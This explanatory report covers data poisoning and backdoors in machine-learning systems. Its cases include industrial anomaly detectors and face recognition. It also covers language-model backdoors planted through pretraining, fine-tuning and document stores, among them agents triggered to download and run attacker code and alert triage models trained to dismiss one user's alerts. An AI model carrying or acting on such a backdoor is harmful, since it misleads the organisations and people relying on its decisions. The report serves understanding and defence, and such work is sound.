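Kravchik and colleagues simulated seven attacks using data from SWaT, a small water treatment plant in Singapore built for research. Each attack falsified a tank's level so that the tank would overflow or run dry, which can also damage a pump. All seven attacks succeeded after 1 to 11 poison sequences when the detector examined two consecutive readings. When it examined 30, six attacks succeeded after 5 to 39 poison sequences.

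Lowering the threshold also made poisoning harder, and the researchers could reduce it to a quarter of its default value without false alarms on the SWaT data. The attacker had other advantages, including full knowledge of the detector, which monitored only three or four signals in each test.

*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), an earlier study of the same kind of detector on SWaT data, concluded that such detectors "cannot easily be manipulated". Most of its planned false readings were far outside the range the sensor had reported during training, but the detectors still strongly resisted poisoning when the researchers tried milder values. Whether an attacker can poison a plant's detector therefore seems to depend heavily on the detector's settings and on how extreme the false reading has to be.

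### A working plant reacts to the poison

In a working plant, the controller acts on the same readings that poison the detector, so a false reading changes how the plant runs. Recorded data can't reproduce this effect. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) examined the problem in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, using a simulated chemical plant with twenty automatic controllers. The plant shuts down if pressure, temperature or liquid levels leave their safe range.

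The controllers compensated for small and medium-sized false readings, but large ones shut the plant down immediately. Poisoning also made the plant less stable, and after four poison sequences, one of the attacks caused shutdowns with smaller false readings than before. An attacker could therefore stop the plant by accident before the detector had learned to ignore the planned attack. The researchers had to build one model to predict how the other sensors would respond and another to predict shutdowns.

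A shutdown costs money but usually protects people, as long as it relies on sensors the attacker does not control. Adding a duplicate level sensor beside the first may not help. Kravchik and colleagues point out that duplicate sensors guard against faults rather than targeted attacks, because they often share a location and a supplier.

An attacker can also corrupt the archive a company uses to train its detector. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, added readings from SWaT attacks to the supposedly normal training data of eleven detectors. Attack readings can also get into training data by accident, for example when someone exports the wrong dates. The table shows six of the detectors. A higher F1 means fewer missed attacks or false alarms.

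| Detector | F1 without poison | Largest fall in F1 | Attack readings missed without poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for sequences | 0.88 | 0.44 | 20% |
| Local outlier factor | 0.88 | 0.66 | 14% |
| Angle-based detector | 0.87 | 0.67 | 20% |
| Autoencoder for single readings | 0.87 | 0.30 | 20% |
| Principal component analysis | 0.81 | 0.05 | 31% |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.00 | 42% |

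Poisoning with attack readings equal to only 1% of the clean data cut the F1 scores of the first three detectors by about half or more. The most stable detectors had lower F1 scores to begin with, and the isolation forest missed 42% of attack readings even before it was poisoned. Choosing a detector only for its resistance to poisoning could therefore leave a plant less safe.

The experiment probably exaggerates the damage, because the added readings could come from the same incidents as the test readings, seconds apart. A detector that compares each new reading with its closest matches would then find a near copy already labeled normal. An attacker planning something new would have no such copy to add.

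Several plants may also train a detector together by sharing changes to the model instead of their data. In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) simulated ten plants by dividing SWaT's records, and let three train on false or replayed data. When the plants simply averaged their changes, the share of targeted attack readings that the detector caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points, but its overall F1 did not fall.

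Physics offers an independent check on such data. Over a time $\Delta t$, the level in a tank with cross-section $A$ should change by

$$\Delta L = \frac{(Q_{\text{in}} - Q_{\text{out}})\,\Delta t}{A}$$

where $Q_{\text{in}}$ and $Q_{\text{out}}$ are the flows in and out. If a tank with a cross-section of 1.5 square metres gains 0.5 cubic metres an hour, its level should rise by about 5.6 mm a minute. In one SWaT attack, the reported level fell by 60 mm a minute while the tank was filling.

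Nijsse and colleagues rejected training data that broke such rules too often. Their nine rules exposed 20 of the 35 recorded attacks, so an attacker could still teach the detector to ignore the other 15. The rules also depend on the flow meters, so an attacker who falsified those readings as well could make the numbers agree.

These experiments provide little evidence about injuries. The seven attacks that Kravchik and colleagues simulated would flood a floor or ruin a pump, and could injure only people nearby. Too much of a treatment chemical in drinking water could harm far more people, but Nijsse and colleagues left the chemical sensors out of their detector because those readings drifted too much. Even if the detector missed the excess, a laboratory that tested the water before it left the plant could still stop it from reaching the public.

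### When an alarm sends police to the wrong person

False alarms can also be dangerous if they bring guards or police. The two cases below resulted from ordinary errors, and nothing suggests that anyone had poisoned the systems.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after face recognition software wrongly matched his driving-licence photo to an image from the shop's camera. They held him for about 30 hours. Before the arrest, a security contractor had picked him out of a set of photographs, but she had seen the theft only on the footage, so her choice was not an independent check on the software.

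In October 2025, a gun-detection system at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's empty crisp packet for a gun. The school system's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it, but the principal did not realise this and reported it to the school's police officer. Armed police then handcuffed and searched the student.

A backdoor in a face recognition system would let an attacker cause a false match on purpose. When an intruder wearing glasses that trigger the backdoor enters as a particular employee, the access log records the employee's name. If the intruder then attacks someone, guards will look for the employee first. The log will seem to be strong evidence against an innocent person, especially if nobody kept the camera images.

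People who have nothing to do with the attack can also activate the backdoor. Chen and colleagues used ordinary glasses as the trigger and found that different people wearing the same pair could activate it. Suppose an attacker chooses a wanted criminal as the target identity, and a railway station scans 100,000 faces a day. If 200 passengers happen to wear the trigger sunglasses and the backdoor works on 80% of them, the system will report 160 false sightings a day.

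Guards would soon stop believing the alarms, but the first few passengers would face officers expecting a dangerous suspect. An officer who asked them to take off their sunglasses and compared their faces with the wanted person's photograph would probably see the mistake within seconds.

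## What changes when a language model supports the decision?

A language model produces text, so it can do work that a scoring model can't. A lender might use one to summarise an application for an underwriter or draft the letter explaining a refusal, though it is unclear how many lenders do. Security teams might use one to sort alerts or review code. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) describes growing use in alert analysis, threat detection and incident response. First-line analysts spend their time closing alerts or passing them on, and most alerts turn out to be harmless. Whether language models can do this job reliably "remains largely underexplored", according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026).

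A language model can do harm even if it only drafts letters. Suppose the 6% lender refuses an applicant because she has been in her job for only eighteen months, but the model's letter gives her income as the reason. She may spend a year trying to earn more, and the lender has broken Regulation B, which requires it to state the reasons it actually used.

### Where false data gets in

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. This stage is called pretraining. Much of the text comes from the web, so anyone who can put text online can try to poison it.

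The developer, or the firm that will use the model, then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as past alerts with the correct answers. A contractor who writes these examples could poison them.

Many firms also connect the model to a store of documents, such as a lender's credit manual. A search program finds the passages closest to each question and adds them to the model's input. A false document in the store leaves the model's parameters unchanged, like a false record in a table that a model reads at prediction time. Unlike prompt injection, it needs no hidden instructions, because it misleads the model with false facts.

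Getting text into pretraining data is harder than posting it online. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted on a web page would reach that data. They found comments on 3.4% of pages in a sample from a public web archive. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to remove low-quality text. Together, these figures imply that an attacker would succeed on about 0.13% of pages. To get 250 poisoned pages into the data, the attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, most of which would have no comments section. The researchers did not post comments on real websites, where moderators might have deleted them.

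### The 250-document study

In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiment on pretraining poisoning up to that time, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models more text, normally 20 tokens per parameter.

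The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. If the backdoor worked, the model would produce nonsense whenever its input contained the trigger. They measured this using perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text.

With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested, while output without the trigger stayed normal. The attack failed with 100 documents. The table shows how small a share of the training data the 250 documents made up.

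| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in the 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but backdooring it took no more poison. At the 6% lender, however, an attacker needs more invented defaults to skew a larger group, because the genuine loans pull the default rate back down. Clean web text probably doesn't counteract a backdoor in this way, since it hardly ever contains the trigger. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for the dilution.

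The same pattern held for a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. When a model was fine-tuned to answer harmful requests if a trigger was present, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

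The share of poison still matters for an availability attack. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poison raised a model's perplexity on clean text. The relative increase, Δ, roughly followed

$$\Delta \approx C\,\epsilon^{a}$$

where ε is the poisoning rate, and *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. An attacker who wants to make a large model worse for everyone therefore needs more poison as the training data grows.

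### From nonsense to a wrong decision

An underwriter who received a page of random words would notice at once and read the application herself. A backdoor would have to produce a believable but false summary to get a bad loan approved, or a plausible reason for dismissing the alert to hide an intruder. Souly and colleagues tested neither kind of backdoor, nor did they test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

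Anthropic says in its own account of the study that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It adds that earlier research found it harder to plant backdoors that corrupt code or bypass safety rules. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a complex way of stealing data to a leading model, which would be much larger than any in the study.

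Later research showed that poisoned pretraining text can lead to a harmful action, but with far more poison. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was a company's name in a file path, which could appear in an ordinary request. The largest agent produced a command that would download and run the attacker's program for 92.7% of the test requests, while agents trained without poison never did.

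The researchers counted a request as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. A result of 92.7% could therefore mean a success rate as low as 8% per attempt. That may be enough for an attacker, because a busy agent encounters the trigger many times.

A different trigger, a rare string of characters planted in text the agent reads, worked on only 10.5% of requests. In one training run with this trigger, cutting the number of poisoned documents from about 500,000 to 2,500 reduced the success rate from 20% to 1.4%. Even 2,500 is ten times the number that was enough to make a model produce nonsense, so the number needed seems to depend heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do.

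Someone who wants to influence loan decisions might find a built-in preference more useful than a command. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to favour one of two companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, 0.1% poison raised the share of comparisons that favoured the attacker's choice from 52.5% to 71.5%. Fine-tuning on clean conversations removed almost all of the effect, lowering the share to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a model trained without poison. The effect faded more in larger models than in smaller ones. But the backdoor that Hu and colleagues studied survived clean training and was stronger in larger models, so neither result necessarily holds for other kinds of poison.

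Some developers also use software to rewrite their training text. Graf and colleagues found that the rewriting removed nonsense text like that used in the 250-document study but kept about two-thirds of the false claims about companies.

### Dismissing every alert about Alice

Fine-tuning gives an attacker a more direct way to change a decision, because the training examples can contain the exact wrong answer the attacker wants. Karlsen and Eilertsen imagine a security team for critical infrastructure that uses a language model to sort alerts. The team replaces it with a fine-tuned version that scores better on a benchmark, unaware that someone has trained the new version to dismiss alerts about a user called Alice.

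The experiment used 1,000 invented alerts, 85% of them harmless. The researchers added 100 malicious alerts about Alice, all labelled harmless, for a poisoning rate of about 9%. They then tested two models on other malicious alerts about her.

| | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | Qwen3 (4 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before fine-tuning | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Accuracy after clean fine-tuning | 96% | 86% |
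| Accuracy after poisoned fine-tuning | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Alice's malicious alerts missed, clean | 20% | 71% |
| Alice's malicious alerts missed, poisoned | 100% | 100% |

The poisoned models missed every malicious alert about Alice, but they may not have learned anything about her. A model that dismissed every alert would be right about 85% of the time, slightly more often than the poisoned models were. Qwen3's accuracy before fine-tuning and its accuracy after poisoning add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the original model flagged every alert and the poisoned one dismissed them all.

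Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how many malicious alerts about other users the poisoned models caught. If they caught none, the attack disabled the whole system, and the team could discover this with a few test alerts. The clean Qwen3 model also performed very poorly on Alice's alerts, so poisoning accounts for only 29 of the 100 percentage points there. The researchers note that real alerts are far more varied than their invented ones.

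Other experiments suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters in fine-tuning too, but the number needed varies. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to plant a backdoor that makes an agent secretly call other software. None worked reliably with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, however little clean data there was, and success became common at about 1,000. The choice of examples also matters. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), sets of the same size drawn from the same pool had success rates ranging from 3% to 80%. A lender that tested its model against only one random set of poisoned examples could therefore badly underestimate the risk.

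A limited search found no comparable experiment in which researchers poisoned a language model to change a credit decision.

### One false page in the credit manual

An attacker who can add documents to the store a language model draws on needs to plant only a few. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) reports an attack on a store of 2,681,468 clean texts. The attacker planted five texts for each question and had no inside knowledge of the search model, yet the language model gave the answer the attacker wanted 97% of the time. The clean texts offered little protection because the language model receives only the few passages that the search program ranks highest.

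The references listed with a poisoned answer may well include the correct passage. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tests a system that answers questions from a store of building rules. A single planted passage appeared among the references in all 225 poisoned answers. It made up about 22% of the references, and the correct rules usually remained alongside it. With five planted passages, the planted share rose to 42%. Someone who opened the references could therefore notice the contradiction, but many users may not open them, since people use such a system partly to avoid reading the rules.

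Testing the system on questions the attacker had not targeted would probably not reveal the poisoning. With five planted passages, accuracy on those questions fell by four percentage points, which could have been chance.

Suppose the 6% lender has a language model look up its refusal threshold in an online credit manual, and an insider adds a memo that lowers the threshold to 3%. The model now recommends refusing everyone in the 4% group. The insider needed only a one-page memo to get a result that previously took 22 invented loans, and checking the loan records against the ledger would not reveal the change.

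This damage is easier to repair than a poisoned model. Once the lender deletes the memo, the next answer can be correct without retraining. The lender still has to find the people it refused while the memo was in use, which it can do only if it recorded which passages the model used.

These experiments do not test lending decisions either. The tests of defences in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) include a store of 24,991 financial documents, but use questions about documents, not loan applications.

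### When the model can act

When a model only advises, a person can still disagree with it. Suppose an intruder sets off ten alerts and a poisoned model marks them all as harmless. If analysts still open a random one in five of the alerts marked harmless, they have an 89% chance of opening at least one of the ten. That chance drops to zero if the model closes the alerts itself and nobody reviews them.

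Closed alerts can also become training data. If the team later fine-tunes the model on its own past decisions, the intruder's alerts enter the new training set labelled "harmless", much as undetected thefts did at the Italian bank.

A poisoned agent can do more damage than a wrong decision. A poisoned alert classifier can only give the wrong label, but the attacker in the study by Hu and colleagues could replace the downloaded program at any time without poisoning the model again. The harm would depend on the agent's permissions. An agent that can read one log file exposes that file, while one with administrator rights could expose the whole network.

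In lending, the equivalent is an agent that can pay out money. If it approves a fraudulent loan and transfers the funds within minutes, the lender has little time to notice. An agent that wrongly refuses people does damage more slowly, but it can send hundreds of refusal letters before anyone reads one.

Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoning could make a coding agent add subtle flaws suited to each program it edits. If a bank used such an agent to write its software, a person or another tool would have to catch the flaws during review.

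### When many firms use the same model

Few firms can afford to pretrain a language model, so many build on the same one. Suppose 20 lenders use separate models, each with a 1% chance of containing a backdoor that leads the lender to refuse a certain kind of applicant. On average, 0.2 lenders will have the backdoor, and an applicant refused by one can almost certainly go to another. If all 20 use the same model, the average is still 0.2, but there is a 1% chance that all of them will refuse the applicant.

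Sharing a model also weakens checks within a firm, because one language model can't independently review another's summaries if both were built from the same poisoned base model. But sharing makes repair easier, since a customer who discovers the poisoning can warn the others, and the supplier can replace the model for everyone.

A backdoor in the shared model reaches every firm only if it survives each firm's own fine-tuning. The evidence on this is mixed, since the command lasted but the preference faded, and all of it comes from models with at most 4 billion parameters.

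Poisoned fine-tuning can also spread between firms that download the same modified model. Karlsen and Eilertsen warn that an attacker could publish a poisoned model on a site such as Hugging Face, where a high benchmark score would attract users. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) notes that attackers can share poisoned adapters, small files that modify an existing model, and that the backdoor can survive when these are combined with harmless adapters.

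A false page in one lender's credit manual normally affects only that lender, but one in an outside service that lenders share, such as a database of lending rules, could affect many of them.

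## Has poisoning of these systems been seen outside research?

Planted files have caused wrong decisions outside research, and the best-documented case involves antivirus software. In March 2013, someone planted doctored files that led Microsoft's security product to block harmless printer software on customers' computers.

An incident should count as a proven case of poisoning only if someone altered data on purpose, a model learned from the altered data, and an identifiable decision went wrong as a result. Equifax's wrong credit scores changed real decisions in 2022, for example, but a coding mistake caused them and no model learned from false data.

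| Incident | Someone altered data on purpose | A model learned from it | An identifiable decision went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctored files at Kaspersky, 2012 | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
| Doctored files at Microsoft, 2013 | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
| False reports to Gmail, 2017–18 | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
| Altered ransomware on VirusTotal | Probably | Claimed | Not shown |
| Sabotaged labels, from a 2022 survey | Claimed | Claimed | Not shown |
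| Equifax's wrong scores, 2022 | No | No | Yes |

### Could spammers poison a word filter?

In the early 2000s, spammers began padding their emails with harmless words to get past Bayesian filters, which score each word. The padding is poisoning if the filter learns misleading scores from it, and evasion if it only disguises the email that contains it.

Security companies disagreed about whether poisoning Bayesian filters worked. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) noticed that their opinions matched what they sold. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, said poisoning worked, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said it had little or no effect.

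The published tests gave mixed results. When Graham-Cumming added random words to a short spam email, only 0.04% of the altered copies got through. But in a 2004 study, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used for training and testing. The filter became more likely to block legitimate mail, and the share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

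Graham-Cumming also tried flooding a filter with spam messages that each contained a single invented word, to dilute the scores of real spam words. He needed 341,700 of these messages, about 34 for every real email in the test, to get 101 of 3,417 spam emails delivered. He concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". Two years later, Nelson and colleagues ruined a filter with only 1% poison, so he was too confident in calling poisoning impractical.

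All of these results came from experiments. The article's only evidence about real spammers is a remark by Process Software that such tricks still appeared very often in spam. Those spammers may simply have wanted their emails to get through.

### Four campaigns against Gmail

Better evidence of intent comes from Google. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) writes that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google counted at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's classifier this way between late November 2017 and early 2018. Such reports can become training labels, so the spammers were trying to relabel Gmail's data.

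Ordinary users have no reason to report spam as legitimate in bulk, so the reports were almost certainly deliberate. But Bursztein does not say whether they reached the training data or let any spam through. He recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute. If Gmail already had such a limit, the campaigns may have had little effect.

The same post describes users of the forum 4chan who left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017. This was also deliberate manipulation, but it targeted the app's ranking, and the post doesn't mention any model trained on the ratings.

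### How antivirus products came to block harmless files

Antivirus companies share suspicious files through VirusTotal and can see each other's verdicts there. In 2010 Kaspersky set out to show that some rivals were copying its verdicts without checking them. According to a 2015 report by Reuters, it created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that it considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 companies had flagged them. (The company's own account mentions 20 files.)

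Its Russian competitor Dr.Web ran a similar test. Boris Sharov, Dr.Web's chief executive, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company sent two slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and said they were harmless. Seven antivirus products flagged them anyway, and a week later half of the products did.

These experiments used files that nobody needed, but in November 2012 Kaspersky's own products began to block real software, including the program that runs the Steam gaming platform. In *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, the company's co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky (2015), explains that someone had spent months submitting copies of these programs with pieces of malicious code added. The company stored the copies as malware. When the developers released new versions of the real programs, its system blocked them because they were too similar to the stored copies.

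Jia and Batchelder (2013) report in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* that Microsoft's automated systems issued three wrong detections on 7 March 2013, affecting an installer for a Brother printer, an Epson service and a small utility program. Hundreds of thousands of customers had problems before Microsoft corrected the detections, which took up to eight hours.

The cause was a batch of clean files that had arrived the day before, containing fragments of the patterns that antivirus products use to recognise malware. Batchelder and Jia (2013) put the number at about 300 in the slides for their talk, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, and add that nobody had seen these files in normal circulation. Such files are very unlikely to arise by accident.

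Whether either incident involved poisoning a model depends on how broadly "model" is defined. Microsoft's software automatically sorted incoming files and wrote new detection rules from them, but neither account makes clear whether this involved a trained classifier. Vassilev and colleagues use the term poisoning for a 2006 attack on a program that wrote detection rules, so the Microsoft incident qualifies by that standard. The Kaspersky incident is a weaker example because its system seems mainly to have compared new files with stored ones.

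Starting on 29 April 2013, Microsoft received about 2,000 more crafted files, which contained junk instead of working software. Its researchers then searched three months of records for signs that anyone had used the method to get a particular program blocked, and found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive. AVG's former technology chief told Reuters that his company had received waves of bad samples about four times a year for roughly four years.

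### Who planted the files?

In August 2015 Reuters published allegations by two anonymous former employees of Kaspersky. They said that for more than ten years the company had tricked rivals, including Microsoft, AVG and Avast, into flagging harmless files as malicious. They also said Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish companies he thought were copying his software.

Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied the accusation, stating that it had "never conducted any secret campaign" of this kind, and dismissed its accusers as disgruntled. When Reuters asked two weeks later about emails from anonymous sources, the company repeated its denial and suggested that the emails might not be genuine.

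The published evidence does not settle whether the allegations are true. The former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters said it had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident. The 2010 experiment shows that the company understood the weakness, but its presentation had also explained the weakness to others. Sharov doubted the allegations.

When the affected companies met privately in 2013, they considered whether the attacker might be a rival antivirus company or a malware author studying how to avoid detection. An Avast executive suspected malware writers who wanted to have fun at the industry's expense. The attacks on Microsoft and Kaspersky are well documented, but the attacker remains unknown.

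### Stories that only look like incidents

*VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in the AVID incident database, describes a case with no known victim. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports about one family of ransomware. Someone had used a tool to generate many variants of a single program and uploaded them within a short time. Some variants would not run, but antivirus products still assigned them to the family.

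An earlier entry on the same case, *added VirusTotal case-study*, claims that the variants poisoned the dataset that machine-learning models use to recognise this ransomware. Neither entry names a company that trained a model on the variants, a harmless program that a scanner blocked, or an attack that got through. The uploader may have been trying to poison a model or testing the tool.

Other stories of poisoning start as teaching material. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, built two security exercises that demonstrate poisoning, one of them using a chatbot that learns from its conversations. Research papers often open with an invented victim, such as a company whose door opens to anyone wearing the right glasses. When such a scenario is retold without its source, it can easily be mistaken for a real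 event. Even Microsoft's slides present a possible future attack in the same layout as the two real ones.

Security companies also have a reason to make the threat sound close, as they did in the dispute over spam filters. In January 2026 the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Интеллекту тесно в банках* that hackers were practising attacks on banks' AI systems. The article relies on estimates from security companies and bankers, who expected AI systems to feature in 5% to 10% of targeted attacks on banks that year, counting prompt injection. It describes no case of a bank's training data being poisoned.

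Later accounts of an alleged attack can also leave out reasons to doubt it. CSO's *How data poisoning attacks corrupt machine learning models* (2021) mentions the 2015 reports about VirusTotal but not that the accusers were anonymous or that the accused company denied everything. Readers can check such a story by looking for a named victim, a date and someone who examined the altered data.

### What do practitioners report?

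Surveys can reveal incidents that companies never announce. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. Twenty-four of them said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems, but the researchers found that only five of the descriptions concerned attacks on machine learning, and two of those concerned poisoning. Most of the rest were too vague to classify or concerned ordinary security problems, such as data breaches.

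One of the two poisoning reports mentions only systems "being retrained to provide false outputs". In the other, employees of a partner company who labeled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work, "harming the models". This suggests that insiders do corrupt labels, but the report is one anonymous reply and does not mention any decision that went wrong.

Another respondent described something "kind of like a poisoning attack". One family of malware had become so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the old one. The cause was a badly configured filter.

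Practitioners disagree about how serious the threat is. Grosse and colleagues cite earlier interviews with 28 organisations, which were more concerned about poisoning than about any other attack on machine learning. In their own survey, 17.2% of respondents thought an attack on their AI systems within the next 12 months was likely or very likely, while 49.6% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. The most common reason respondents gave for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders could not reach their training data. This is a reasonable response to the threat from outsiders, but it does not address insiders, such as a resentful labeller.

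In a survey of 12 professionals by Kakkad and colleagues, those with a security background were more worried about such attacks, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. If this holds more widely, the people who build credit models may not be the ones who worry about poisoning, but 12 people are far too few to establish that.

Neither survey says much about lenders. Only 5% of the respondents in the larger one, about seven people, worked in finance or insurance.

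### Why is there no confirmed case at a lender?

These surveys, incident records and news stories contain no confirmed case of a poisoned credit model at a bank or credit bureau. They are a small selection, and few cover the years since 2024, so a case may have been reported elsewhere. But there are four plausible reasons why confirmed cases would be scarce.

The simplest explanation is that such attacks are rare. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work that found many academic attacks impractical. Credit models are also harder and slower to poison than spam filters or malware scanners.

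Criminals may also find ordinary fraud more profitable. Suppose a fraud ring took out 200 loans from the 6% lender and repaid them all to plant a backdoor like the one tested on the "Loan" dataset. At 60 dollars a loan, this would cost 12,000 dollars, and the ring would have to wait for the lender to train its next model. Defaulting on the same loans would gain it about 188,000 dollars straight away. An analyst quoted by Kommersant makes the same point about attacks on banks in general, saying that deception and malware still work and take less effort.

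This reasoning applies to thieves, but not to an employee who can edit records at no cost or to someone who wants other people to be refused.

Lenders may also fail to recognise poisoning when it happens. Hyrum Anderson of Microsoft told CSO that when a model gets much worse after retraining, it is "probably immaterial" whether the cause was an attack or a bad batch of data. That makes sense for an engineer who has to get the model working again, but if the lender simply replaces the data, nobody finds out whether someone altered them on purpose. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that there are still no clear methods for detecting attacks on a model's integrity or identifying who is responsible.

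Finally, a lender that discovers an attack may keep quiet about it. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) could assemble only 32 AI security incidents of all kinds for *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, and found that published reports left out crucial facts about the company and its system. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) add in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* that there are no practical standards for reporting such incidents. Banks can, however, share what they know through ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems run by the US research organisation MITRE. Citigroup, JPMorganChase and Lloyds have all contributed to a MITRE project to improve it. Their participation shows interest in the problem, but not that any of them has been attacked.

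The lack of reports of poisoning by outside attackers is probably mostly due to the rarity of such attacks and the profits from ordinary fraud. It is much weaker evidence that insiders are not poisoning these systems. Microsoft learned of its problem because customers complained that their printer software had stopped working, and its engineers could compare the blocked file with the original. An applicant refused by a poisoned model has nothing similar to check the decision against and may assume that the lender was right.

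## Which defences limit the harm, and what do they cost?

A lender can defend against a fabricated default record before it enters the training data, during training, when the model scores an application, or after a refusal. The earliest defences can protect every applicant, but they also affect genuine records, and some can cause creditworthy applicants to be refused even when there is no attack.

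### Keeping false records out

The simplest defence is to let fewer people write to the data. Alparslan recommends read-only access for everyone who does not need to record cases. The same limits should apply to the software that assembles the data, because anyone who can change it can control which records reach the model. A lender could also require a second employee to approve every change to a loan's outcome. An insider who wanted to relabel 20 defaults as repaid would then need an accomplice or a careless colleague. If the lender corrects 500 outcomes a year and each approval takes five minutes, approvals would take about 42 hours a year.

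Access rules don't help if a record is already false when it arrives. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues for the US standards institute, NIST (2025), therefore also recommends tracking where data came from and attesting that nobody has altered it since. But if a vendor invents 22 loans and signs them digitally, the signature is still valid. Records of origin help more after an attack, because a lender that stops trusting the vendor can find everything the vendor supplied. The lender may then have to discard thousands of genuine loans to remove the 22 false ones.

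Waiting before training on new data allows time for false records to be discovered. A bank that waits a month will have heard from many customers about thefts it had recorded as legitimate payments. The delay matters little to a lender, which has to wait for loan outcomes anyway, but it is a serious drawback for a malware scanner. About 560,000 new malicious files appear each day, so a scanner trained only on files at least two weeks old would not have been trained on the latest 7.8 million.

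A lender can also cap how many records it accepts from each source. If each supplier could add at most five loans to a group, an attacker would need to control five suppliers to insert 22 invented defaults. Caps suit spam filters, where each honest user contributes only a few reports. They suit lending less well, because a lender may buy most of its loan histories from one or two brokers, and a cap would then remove far more true records than false ones.

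### Why filters miss coordinated poison

RONI, short for "Reject On Negative Impact", tests each new record before accepting it. The defender trains one model with the record and one without it, compares them on a set of test cases, and leaves the record out if it makes the model noticeably worse. RONI stopped the dictionary emails sent to SpamBayes but not the targeted ones.

Jagielski and colleagues explain that RONI worked on the dictionary emails because a single email did measurable damage. Most poison records do little damage individually. At the 6% lender, one invented default raises the 4% group's default rate to 4.1% and changes no decision, so RONI would accept it, and would accept the other 21 if it tested each separately. In a test on house prices, one model's error was 18% higher with RONI than with no defence.

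RONI is also slow, because the defender has to train models repeatedly to judge individual records. The test cases may themselves contain poison.

Other filters look for records that differ from the rest. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five such filters but did not test RONI. Some measured how far a record lay from the average of its class or from its nearest neighbours, and another measured how badly a model fitted it. Each filter discarded the most unusual 5% of the records in each class before training.

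None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters. They then designed new attacks to evade them, adding poison equal to 3% of the clean records. Despite the defences, these attacks raised a spam filter's error rate on the Enron emails from 3% to 24%. They also raised the error rate of a model that separates praise from criticism in film reviews from 12% to 29%.

The attacks succeeded partly because the poison records resembled one another. A lone false record stands out, but several similar ones can make each other look normal. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) identifies the same weakness in such filters, which assume that poison lies far from clean data. Filters are therefore better at catching scattered typing errors than an attacker's coordinated records.

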